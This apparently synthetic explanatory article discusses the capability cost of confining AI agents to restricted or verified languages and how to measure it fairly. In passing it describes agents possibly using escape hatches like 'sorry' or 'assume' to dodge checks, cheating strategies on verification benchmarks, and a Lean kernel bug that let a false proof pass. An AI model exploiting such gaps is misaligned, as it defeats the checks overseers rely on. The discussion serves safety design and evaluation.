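# How much capability AI agents lose when they must write in restricted programming languages

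## Restricted languages and the reasons for imposing them on agents

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions such as reading files, querying a database, sending email or changing a program. Many agents act by writing code, usually in a common language such as Python, which will run nearly any grammatically well-formed program. Some researchers propose letting agents act only through programs in a language that a machine can check before anything runs. A *restricted language* here is a programming language, or a subset of one, that an agent must use and that rules out programs a common language would accept. Rust's restrictions are fairly mild. Dafny, Verus and Lean make it possible to impose a much stricter requirement, a machine-checked proof that the code does what its author said it should.

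Restricted languages are attractive for their safety, but a rule strict enough to exclude dangerous programs also excludes some useful ones, and an agent may write poorly in the language that remains. Researchers measure the resulting loss of capability against a *baseline*, a less restricted way of working such as Python code or ordinary tool calls.

### Tool calls and code

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, gives the model descriptions of its tools, carries out its requests and returns the results as more text. The model usually makes a request with a *tool call*, a short message in a data format called JSON that names a function and its arguments. The model reads the result, then issues the next call.

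A model can instead write a program that calls the tools. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. To find the circumference of one circle and the area of one square, an agent limited to tool calls emits two JSON messages, while an agent that writes code produces one Python script that calls both functions and prints both answers.

The difference grows when one step uses the output of another. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. With tool calls, the whole transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for) for a two-hour meeting. With code, the transcript moves between variables without passing through the model. Anthropic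 also has the agent load tool descriptions only when it needs them, which in one example cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

Patel and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on 309 function-calling problems. Of 14 models, 11 did at least as well writing Python as issuing JSON calls. The other three (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini) scored 19.7 to 26.9 percentage points lower in Python. Their scripts failed to run because they wrote out the symbol for a line break where the script needed an actual new line, so a format can greatly lower an agent's score without testing its reasoning.

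*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces the use of code for agents' actions from PAL and Program-of-Thoughts, in which models wrote Python to do arithmetic, through CodeAct, which used Python for an agent's actions, to the agent platform OpenHands. When an agent acts by writing programs, developers can build safety rules into the language it must use. A program lays out many steps in advance, so a checker can examine them together, whereas a harness can inspect tool calls only as they arrive.

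### What a machine can check before a program runs

How much it can examine depends on the language. Here is a Python function that finds the largest number in a list:

```python
def maximum(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Python confirms that this text is well formed and then runs it. The program crashes on the first line of the body if the list is empty, or when it tries to compare items if the list contains a number and a word. Both errors appear only while the program is running, when an agent may already have sent half the emails.

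The next step is to add types. A *type* classifies values: whole number, text, list of whole numbers. Only the first line changes:

```python
def maximum(xs: list[int]) -> int:
```

A *type checker* examines a program without running it and rejects any operation whose types do not fit, so it catches the list with a word in it. In Python this is a separate tool that a programmer can ignore. In Rust and Scala it is part of the *compiler*, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, so code that fails the check does not compile. But the types `list[int]` and `int` do not specify what the function should do. A version that always returned 0 would pass the check, and so would a call with an empty list.

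To say what the function is for takes a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program must do. In Dafny, which the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual* describes as a language with built-in specification constructs, the function looks like this:

```dafny
method Maximum(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures best in xs
  ensures forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= best
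{
  best := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant best in xs
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= best
  {
    if xs[i] > best { best := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line obliges every caller to show that the list is not empty. The `ensures` lines state that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. A *verifier* then tries to prove that the code meets these conditions for every possible input, which testing cannot do. The `invariant` lines state facts that hold on every pass through the loop. They have no effect on the running program, but the verifier needs them. The programmer or agent has to find them, which is easy here and hard in a large program.

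Dafny turns the code and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an *SMT solver*, a program that checks such formulas automatically. Verus does the same for Rust code. The solver sometimes fails to reach an answer, and the verifier then rejects the program even if it is correct.

Lean, by contrast, is a *proof assistant*, a system in which someone writes out the proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, and a small trusted core called the kernel checks every step. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) note in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* that the program and the theorem about it are therefore separate objects in Lean, whereas Dafny and Verus interleave the proof with the code. Lean is also a full programming language. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean* that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated the C compression library zlib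 into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input.

### Four properties of a restriction

The terms "safe" and "hard" cover at least four properties of a language, which have different drawbacks, though people often treat them as a single scale.

A language is *rare* if models have seen little of it in training. Rarity depends more on a language's history than on the language itself, and it can change. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's main mathematical library has 2.5 million lines and that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone has over 13 million. This code is mathematics, though, and may not teach a model much about writing a web server in Lean.

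A language is *strict* if its compiler rejects many programs that other languages would run. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and it rejects code that might use memory after releasing it or let two threads change the same data at once. Strictness causes an agent more failed attempts, but each error message also gives the agent some information.

A language is *limited in effects* if programs can touch only the files, network addresses and other resources that someone has granted them. The main example is Scala 3 with *capture checking*, an experimental compiler feature. Access to a file takes the form of a program value, a *permission object*, and the type of every other value records which permission objects it can use. A function whose type lists none can calculate, but it cannot write to a disk or send a message. (The Scala literature calls permission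 objects "capabilities", which invites confusion with capability in the sense of ability.)

Finally, code is *verified* if it comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. A rule that agents must write verified code has to require proofs as well as a suitable language, because a language like Lean also runs programs without such proofs.

| Language | Rare? | Strict? | Limited in effects? | Verified? |
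|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | No | No | No | No |
| Rust | No, though less common than Python | Yes | No | No |
| Scala 3 with capture checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dafny | Yes | Yes | Memory only | Yes, against the specification given |
| Verus | Yes | Yes | Memory only | Yes, against the specification given |
| Lean | Yes for software, less so for mathematics | Yes | Partly: types mark input and output, but not which file | Only where someone demands a theorem |

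Which restrictions a language combines matters for both safety and measurement. A Rust program can satisfy the compiler and still delete a user's home directory, because Rust's rules concern memory, not file deletion. If an agent does worse in Dafny than in Python, the cause may be the lack of Dafny examples in its training or the work of writing proofs, and only a well-designed comparison can separate the two.

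Nearly all of these languages also have *escape hatches*, features that switch checking off locally. Rust has `unsafe`. Lean has `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny has `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a fact without proof. Human experts occasionally need these features, but an agent under pressure to finish could use them to avoid the restriction altogether. Scala's *Safe Mode* therefore defines a subset for agent-written code that bans unchecked type casts and runtime reflection, which can prevent the compiler from tracking a permission object. Before running the verifier, Bursuc and colleagues screen each model's answer for known bypasses, including cheating strategies they found during their own experiments.

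### The safety motive

Developers can already restrain agents by listing permitted commands, requiring users to confirm risky steps, or training the model to behave. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission lists are too coarse and that users tire of confirmations and stop reading them. It also objects that these lists don't track how information moves between permitted steps. Suppose an agent may read a private file and may also send requests to a cloud service. Each step is legitimate by itself, so a permission list allows both, and so does a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which resources a program can reach. The harm comes from data flowing from the file into the request, which a type checker can track because it analyzes the program's code.

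A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a program that breaks its rules. If the checker is sound and every action of the agent has to pass through it, then no action breaks the rules, whatever the input and whatever the model intends. Odersky and colleagues therefore treat the model in their Scala system, TACIT, as a possible attacker. The model may be pursuing its own aims, following instructions that someone hid in a web page, or making a mistake, but in each case the compiler rejects any program that breaks the rules. Training gives no such assurance, because the evidence that a trained model behaves well comes from tests, and the next situation may be unlike any of them.

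Odersky and colleagues argue that such restrictions are justified even though the best models already resist most attempts to hijack them. They expect businesses to soon run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, and at that scale, they say, ordinary mistakes will open serious security holes. This argument seems right, and it supports using a checker for the most important rules, but it leaves open whether every line an agent writes needs checking.

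### What the guarantee leaves out

A checker enforces only what the types or the specification express. Without the line `ensures best in xs`, the Dafny example would accept a program that returns the largest number plus one. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the specifications in their benchmark, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy, some because a language model had translated them badly and some because the people who wrote them had left things out. The same limit applies to any proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can show that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement." If the agent writes its own specification, the value of the guarantee depends on what the agent chose to specify.

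Nobody has a specification for much of what agents do. It is hard to define in logic, for example, what counts as a good reply to an angry customer. Odersky and colleagues therefore regard types as a middle ground. They acknowledge that their types do not stop an agent from giving wrong answers or from leaking information about a secret through the time a calculation takes. The types also do not control what an external program does if the agent is allowed to launch one.

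The guarantee also depends on the checker being sound, and in 2026 Lean's kernel was found to have a soundness bug. On July 25 a programmer published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which the kernel accepted because of a missing check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how another researcher soon reduced it to a short proof of the statement "false", from which anything follows. The Lean team had a fix within an hour of the researcher's report. A slightly outdated copy of nanoda, an independent checker meant to catch such errors, had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug of its own.

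The repair went well beyond the one bug, and by October Lean shipped with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote under close human supervision. De Moura notes that the compiler and runtime beneath it could still contain errors, so a second version in Rust guards against those. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Con-leche's creator had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Even so, the Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a stricter procedure for them, in which a person states the theorem separately and a tool confirms that the proof establishes exactly that theorem. Users of Dafny and Verus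 must trust much more software, because the solver and the translation into logic are far larger than Lean's kernel.

The incomplete specification looks like the harder of the two weaknesses to fix. Engineers can add a second checker, but no checker can supply a requirement that nobody wrote down. Even with these weaknesses, the guarantee is stronger than anything training offers. Whether it is worth having in practice depends on how much capability an agent loses when it must work in such a language and, if the loss is real, whether developers would keep the restriction while their rivals work without it.

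## Four ways to count lost capability

An agent that moves from Python to a restricted language may solve fewer tasks, use more resources on each task, be unable to do some kinds of task, or write programs that pass the checker but run badly. A restriction can cause a large loss of one kind and little of another, so each needs its own measure.

### Success, cost, range and quality

Most studies report a *success gap*, which is the share of tasks an agent solves in the baseline setting minus the share it solves in the restricted setting, in percentage points. The agent gets the same budget in both settings.

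The *cost multiple* is the money, tokens or time the agent needs under the restriction, divided by what it needs in the baseline for the same result. For a single problem, *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the expected cost of one attempt by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs $0.10 and works one time in four, a correct solution costs $0.40 on average. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. It gives infinity when the probability is zero, so a single impossible task would make the average over many tasks infinite.

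Impossible tasks are better counted as *loss of range*, the share of tasks that the agent cannot express in the restricted language or that nobody can specify. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tried to attach formal specifications and proofs to 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects. All three of the verification tools they used failed on 22 of the tasks (8%). Most of those 22 changes only renamed or moved code, and the others altered things like function signatures or internal data structures, which a statement about inputs and outputs does not capture. The specification writers could see the correct solution to every task, so the share would probably be higher for an agent starting from a vague request.

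*Loss of quality* concerns the programs that the checker accepts. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that produced verified Dafny programs for 75 of 100 easy programming problems. Only 32 of the 75 passed the problems' original tests, because 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. On 100 medium problems, the agent verified 52 programs, of which 6 passed. No program failed because of a wrong answer. A specification of the right answer does not require the program to be fast, so a success gap based only on proofs would miss these failures.

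The success gap and the cost multiple can disagree sharply even on the same data. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Budget per task | Solved in Python | Solved in the restricted language |
|---|---|---|
| $0.75 | 70% | 20% |
| $1.00 | 80% | 50% |
| $1.25 | 82% | 80% |
| $2.00 | 83% | 82% |

At $1.00 per task the success gap is 30 points, but the agent reaches 80% in the restricted language for $1.25, so the cost multiple at that level is only 1.25. This could happen if the agent usually has a nearly finished program at $1.00 and spends the last $0.25 fixing compiler errors. Conversely, if success in the restricted language levelled off at 77% however much the agent spent, the gap at $1.00 might be as small as 3 points, but the agent would never reach 80%.

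The measured gap also depends on how many model calls the experiment allows. *WybeCoder* (2026) plots success against the number of calls for the same set of problems. The share of programs that pass tests climbs quickly towards 100%, while the share with a finished proof climbs much more slowly.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Isolating the effect of the language requires the same tasks, model, harness, budget and number of attempts in both settings. Published comparisons often fail to match at least one of these, which can overstate or understate the capability loss.

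The most obvious fault in these comparisons is that they use different tasks for each language. Bursuc and colleagues report success rates of 82% on 3,029 Dafny specifications, 44% on 2,334 Verus specifications and 27% on 7,141 Lean specifications, so the spread may partly reflect the problems rather than the languages. *AlgoVeri* (2026) avoids this by aligning its tasks across all three languages.

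Researchers often create matching tasks by translating Python problems, but translation can introduce errors. Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova (2025), in *SwiftEval*, examined popular translated benchmarks for Apple's Swift. One problem asks for a number rounded to the nearest integer, and its tests expect 8.5 to become 8, as in Python, although Swift's rounding function gives 9. Another asks for a list of any length to be converted to a tuple, which is impossible in Swift because its tuples have fixed sizes. In one translated set, 10% of the problems had critical faults involving tuples. Failing such a problem is not evidence about a model's ability to write Swift. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, address this by keeping each problem's description in English and testing only what the program reads and prints. They inspected about 500 tasks by hand and found no inconsistencies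 between languages.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of language, so a figure for the capability lost by writing in Rust means little without the model's name. Ivanova and colleagues found that, on the same recent problems, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B fell from 64.4% in Python to 2.8% in Rust, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.1% in Python and 70.5% in Rust.

Memorised solutions inflate the Python baseline. Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, for which an agent must write a fix (a *patch*) that passes hidden tests. Because the projects are public, models may have been trained on the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one bug report, reproduced the original fix, including the class and method names. Claude Opus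 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced fixes or problem text for some tasks. A memorised Python patch probably helps less when the agent has to write Rust or Dafny, so memorisation exaggerates how much capability a restriction removes. The best protection is to use problems published after the model's training ended. Ivanova and colleagues did so for their main results, after finding that scores dropped in steps at the models' training cut-off dates.

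A weakened baseline has the opposite effect and makes the capability loss look smaller than it is. When Odersky and colleagues compared Scala programs with tool calls, the Scala agent received results as typed records, while the baseline agent received raw JSON. The Scala agent did slightly better on customer-service tasks, which the researchers attribute to the typed records and the compiler's error messages. A Python baseline with the same typed records would show how much of that gain comes from Scala.

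Ma and colleagues handle the same difficulty well. When they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification for each task in SWE-bench Verified, its success rate rose from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. Because a specification also reveals which functions need changing, they ran another baseline in which the agent received only that information, and it scored 88.2%. Knowing which functions to change therefore accounts for 3.2 of the 10.1 points gained, and the rest of the specification accounts for the other 6.9.

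The two agents should also have equal budgets. If the agent in the restricted language gets a dozen rounds of compiler feedback, the Python agent should get an equal allowance for running tests or trying again. *AxDafny* compares an agent that revises its work over 15 rounds with a single attempt by GPT-5.5, which shows the value of the whole system but not how much of it comes from extra computation. In a stricter test in *AlgoVeri*, GPT-OSS-120B could generate the same amount of text whether it repaired failed programs or wrote new ones, and repair brought no advantage.

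### Proof rates and test scores

Even when all these conditions hold, subtracting a proof success rate from a test pass rate doesn't show how much capability agents lose to verification. The two rates measure success at different tasks, and the task that requires a proof is harder. Tests also accept some wrong programs, which raises the test pass rate and makes the loss look larger than it is.

Several audits of SWE-bench have found faulty patches that pass its tests. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that additional test cases exposed errors in 92 of 584 previously passing patches (15.7%) on SWE-bench Verified and in 170 of 599 (28.4%) on SWE-bench Lite, a separate selection of 300 tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews another audit, PatchDiff, which covered 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all of the projects' own tests, rather than just the benchmark's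 selection, exposed 68 faulty patches (7.8%). Automatically generated tests then found 260 patches that behaved differently from the human fix, 215 of which the projects' tests had missed.

Ma and colleagues looked harder still. For each patch by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed the hidden tests, a language model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the human fix would pass. It succeeded so often that the score fell from 85.0% to 58.2% of the 500 tasks. That is 134 of 425 passing patches, or 32%. (The paper's own figure of 26.8% is a share of all 500 tasks, although the text describes it as a share of passing patches.)

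Not all of these differences are errors, because the human fix may do things that nobody asked for. The PatchDiff team examined 77 of their suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The 32% is therefore probably too high an estimate of plain mistakes. The 7.8% is almost certainly too low, because it counts only what existing tests could catch. The true rate for SWE-bench Verified lies between the two and is large compared with most of the language effects that researchers hope to measure.

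Usefulness is a stricter measure than correctness. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency. The adjustment was needed because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Some of their objections were about style, which a proof of correctness would not fix either.

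Correct solutions can also fail the tests. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed and found that 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken because their tests are too strict or too weak, or their instructions are poor. A baseline score can therefore be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

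Suppose an agent proved its code correct on 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (an invented figure; the others here are real). That would appear to be a loss of 25 points compared with the 85.0% that passed the tests, but no loss compared with the 58.2% that survived the audit.

Proof rates also miss some failures, because an agent can prove the wrong thing. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that three agent systems between them produced certified Lean code for 109 of 161 problems, but only 63 passed an end-to-end audit. In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) asked agents to turn Python programs into Lean programs with theorems. Every file from Codex and Claude Code passed Lean's type checker, but a language-model judge gave their theorems at most 0.105 out of 1 for how well they matched those of human experts.

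The remedy is to apply the same final check to both settings. Ma and colleagues did this when they told Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own specification, verify an implementation against it and then submit an ordinary Python patch. The same hidden tests graded these patches and the baseline patches. The agent solved between 83.8% and 85.6% of the tasks, depending on the verification tool, and 85.0% without verification. Verification therefore changed the success rate by about one point at most, although the agent may have spent much more when using it.

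### Reading a gap of a few points

Differences as small as one point could be due to chance. On SWE-bench Lite, Odersky and colleagues found that the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 130 of the 300 tasks (43.33%) with tool calls and 125 (41.67%) in Scala.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample of all the tasks that its designers might have chosen. The 95% confidence interval for a gap is then the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the two settings had used separate sets of N tasks, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error would be

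√( p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N ),

which comes to 4.0 points here. The interval runs from a gain of 6.2 points under the restriction to a loss of 9.6.

Both settings used the same tasks, however, and Miller recommends comparing the results task by task, which cancels out differences in difficulty that affect both agents. This *paired* calculation requires results for individual tasks, which authors often leave out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), which can be used when those results are missing. For the Scala result this gives 2.9 points, and an interval from a gain of 3.9 to a loss of 7.3. This assumes that the two settings have different outcomes on about 73 tasks, with 39 solved only with tool calls and 34 only with Scala. One model using two interfaces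 may have different outcomes on fewer tasks than two different models do, which would narrow the interval somewhat.

A sample of 300 tasks is too small to establish that the drop was real. If it was, it may have occurred because shell commands are awkward to express through the Scala interface, as Odersky and colleagues suggest.

For success rates near 50% and one run per task, the rule simplifies to a gap of more than about 1/√N before anyone should read much into it. That is 5.8 points for 300 tasks and 4.5 for 500. A gap of 1.7 points would need roughly 3,400 tasks to stand out from chance.

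Repeating runs is usually easier than adding new tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging repeated runs removes much of this noise. For a benchmark of 164 questions, Wang calculates that the smallest detectable difference falls from 11 points with unpaired single runs to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, however often the agent repeats them.

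A gap too small to detect also does not prove that a restriction leaves capability intact. A researcher can claim that an agent loses less than two points in a language only if the upper end of the interval for the loss is below two, and the Scala interval extends past seven.

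## Rare languages: what scarce training data costs

For the rarest languages, the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. But most languages that researchers propose for agents, such as capture-checked Scala, are strict as well as rare. To separate the effects of strictness and rarity, researchers can compare languages that are equally strict but not equally rare, or add training data for one language and see how much the gap shrinks.

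Models learn a language in two stages. In *pre-training* they learn to predict the next token in a large body of text and code. In *post-training* developers refine the model with selected examples and with exercises that software can mark. Rare languages are at a disadvantage in both stages. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) note in *Agnostics* that the largest public collection of training code has about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 each of Julia and Fortran. Each new language also usually needs its own post-training exercises and tests, which few people have the expertise to write.

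### Nine languages from common to almost unknown

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) gave four models the same problems in nine languages. They ranked the languages by number of public GitHub repositories, from Python with 21.5 million to MoonBit with 400. Gleam had 2,900, and both it and MoonBit are so new that the models' training data can have included very little of either.

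The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short exercises, and from McEval-Hard, a set of 227 harder ones that the researchers assembled. For each problem, the models had to write a single function, given its first line. They attempted every problem ten times, and the score, *pass@1*, is the average share of problems solved in one attempt.

| Languages | Average pass@1, all problems | Range on the hard problems |
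|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 79% | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 62% | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 9% | 0–1% |

Even the 9% overstates the models' ability. One MBPP exercise asks for the volume of a cube, and since the prompt supplies the function's first line, the model only has to write `return l * l * l`, which would also be correct in Java. On the hard problems, where knowledge of Java helps less, no model scored above about 1% in either language.

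The types of failure show that most of this loss comes from scarce training data. In Gleam and MoonBit, about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failed programs contained syntax errors, meaning they broke the language's grammar. For o3-mini in Gleam, the share reached 90%. In the seven better-known languages it was typically below 10%, although Java reached about 30%. The remaining failures were programs that parsed but crashed or gave wrong answers. Gleam's type checker is strict, but it can only examine programs that parse, so strictness cannot explain most of these failures.

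Haskell has one of the strictest compilers in wide use and Racket will run almost anything that parses, but Haskell has seven times as many public repositories. On the hard problems, o3-mini scored 84% in Haskell and 52% in Racket, and GPT-4o scored 54% and 32%. The two Qwen models did about equally badly in both languages. A strict compiler therefore doesn't much hinder a good model trained on enough code in the language.

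Performance depends on more than the amount of public code. Lua has about half as many repositories as R, yet the models did better in Lua in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest this is because Lua looks more like Python. Agents should therefore lose less capability than a restricted language's rarity suggests if the language borrows the syntax of a common one.

All four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B) were old when the study appeared in June 2026. The training data of the two OpenAI models ended in October 2023. The 62% for the middle group is probably too low for current models, since the loss already varied among these four. On the hard problems, Qwen 3 scored 43 points lower in Haskell than in Python, while o3-mini scored only 5 points lower. The 9% is best read as the score for a language that a model has hardly seen, and Gleam may no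 longer be such a language.

### What examples, documentation and training recover

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried several ways to teach the models Gleam and MoonBit. They tried all of them only on Qwen 2.5 Coder. This table gives its scores on the hard problems. It scored 70.6% on the same problems in Python.

| Help given to Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
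| Five similar functions in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Relevant documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training, then instruction transfer | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Adding examples or documentation to the prompt helped on easy problems but did little for hard ones. Five examples raised o3-mini's score on the MoonBit version of HumanEval from 7% to 39%. Examples reduced syntax errors by 15%, while documentation reduced them by 9%, perhaps because models learn grammar more easily from code than from a description of it. To test the limits of prompting, the researchers compiled a manual covering everything the benchmark problems required, which no real user could do in advance. With it, Qwen 2.5 Coder still solved only 1.8% of the hard problems in Gleam and 6.6% in MoonBit.

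Training worked much better. *Fine-tuning* used functions paired with descriptions of what they do, and such pairs are scarce in a new language. Further pre-training could use every available source file and all the documentation, which gave it 28.3 million tokens of Gleam, compared with 3.6 million for fine-tuning. Because further pre-training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, the team applied it to the *base model*, the version before a developer trains it to follow instructions.

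They then restored that ability with arithmetic. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. The team subtracted the weights of the original base model from those of the finished Qwen model, and added the difference to the base model they had trained on Gleam:

new weights = Gleam-trained base + (finished model − original base)

This *instruction transfer* requires almost no resources, and it doubled the score on the hard Gleam problems. The combined method recovered more than a third of the loss in Gleam and almost half of it in MoonBit, using very little data compared with pre-training. It requires access to the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as GPT-4o. Anyone who wants a closed model to learn a new restricted language has to rely on prompts or persuade its developer to train it.

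### Esoteric languages without an agent's tools

The rarest languages in these experiments are *esoteric* ones, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) sets 80 short programming problems in five of them. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs read like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few elementary functions. Nobody uses these languages commercially, so AI developers have little reason to train models on them.

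The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, five models scored between 0% and 11.2%. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, in Befunge-98 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter. Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, a gain indistinguishable from chance. Models that could see the interpreter's output and revise their program up to five times did only slightly better.

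Examples in the prompt help more when the language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes an experiment in which researchers checked a model's solutions by hand and added the correct ones to the prompt. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy. Sharma and Chopra attribute such gains to these languages' similarity to Python.

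The benchmark paper attributes most of the collapse in its results to scarce training data, though it acknowledges that proving this would take an experiment with an invented language and controlled amounts of training. There is good reason to doubt this explanation, because the languages are also awkward by design, and even an expert would find Brainfuck slow to write in. The scores also do not follow the amount of public code. Befunge-98 has 86 tagged repositories on GitHub and Whitespace has 125, yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. The benchmark therefore shows how badly models can do when a language is both rare and awkward, and it overstates the effect of rarity alone.

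### The same problems with an agent's tools

Those results came from models that could only write answers and, in some versions, revise them. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same 80 problems to full coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The percentages of problems solved were:

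| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

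On SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python, all six agents score between 73.0% and 79.6%. Their ability in a familiar language therefore gives almost no indication of how they will cope with an unfamiliar one. (The paper's settings list the Kimi model as `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an earlier version, so the lowest scores may belong to that model.)

Between the two studies, GPT-5.4 xhigh's score rose from 0% to 100% in Whitespace and from at most 6.2% to 98.8% in Brainfuck. The conditions also changed. In the later study, each agent had a workspace where it could write files, use a *shell* (a command line for running other programs), and run the interpreter as often as it liked on its own test inputs. It could submit up to three answers per problem, though it learned only how many of the six hidden tests each one passed. It also worked through all 80 problems in one session, so it could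 reuse anything it had built for earlier problems.

The strongest agents had found a better method, and extra attempts explained only part of their advantage. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of interpreter runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 improved as the limit rose, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom throughout. Writing more did not explain the advantage either, since Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet.

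### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

That method was *metaprogramming*, which means writing a program in a familiar language to generate source code in the required one. Brainfuck shows why it helps. A Brainfuck program's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, while `+` and `-` change the number in the current cell. Because cells have no names, the author has to count every earlier movement of the pointer to know which cell a `+` will change, and one extra `>` near the start can make all the later commands act on the wrong cells.

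A Python program can do the counting. This is a much simplified version of what the agents wrote:

```python
class Brainfuck:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code = ""
        self.position = 0

    def add(self, cell, amount):
        distance = cell - self.position
        self.code += ">" * distance + "<" * -distance
        self.code += "+" * amount
        self.position = cell

TOTAL, CARRY = 2, 5
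bf = Brainfuck()
bf.add(TOTAL, 3)
bf.add(CARRY, 1)
print(bf.code)      # prints >>+++>>>+
```

The variable `position` tracks the pointer's location, which isn't written anywhere in the Brainfuck code. The agent can now refer to `TOTAL` and `CARRY` by name. To move `CARRY` to another cell, it changes one number and reruns the script, which corrects every pointer movement.

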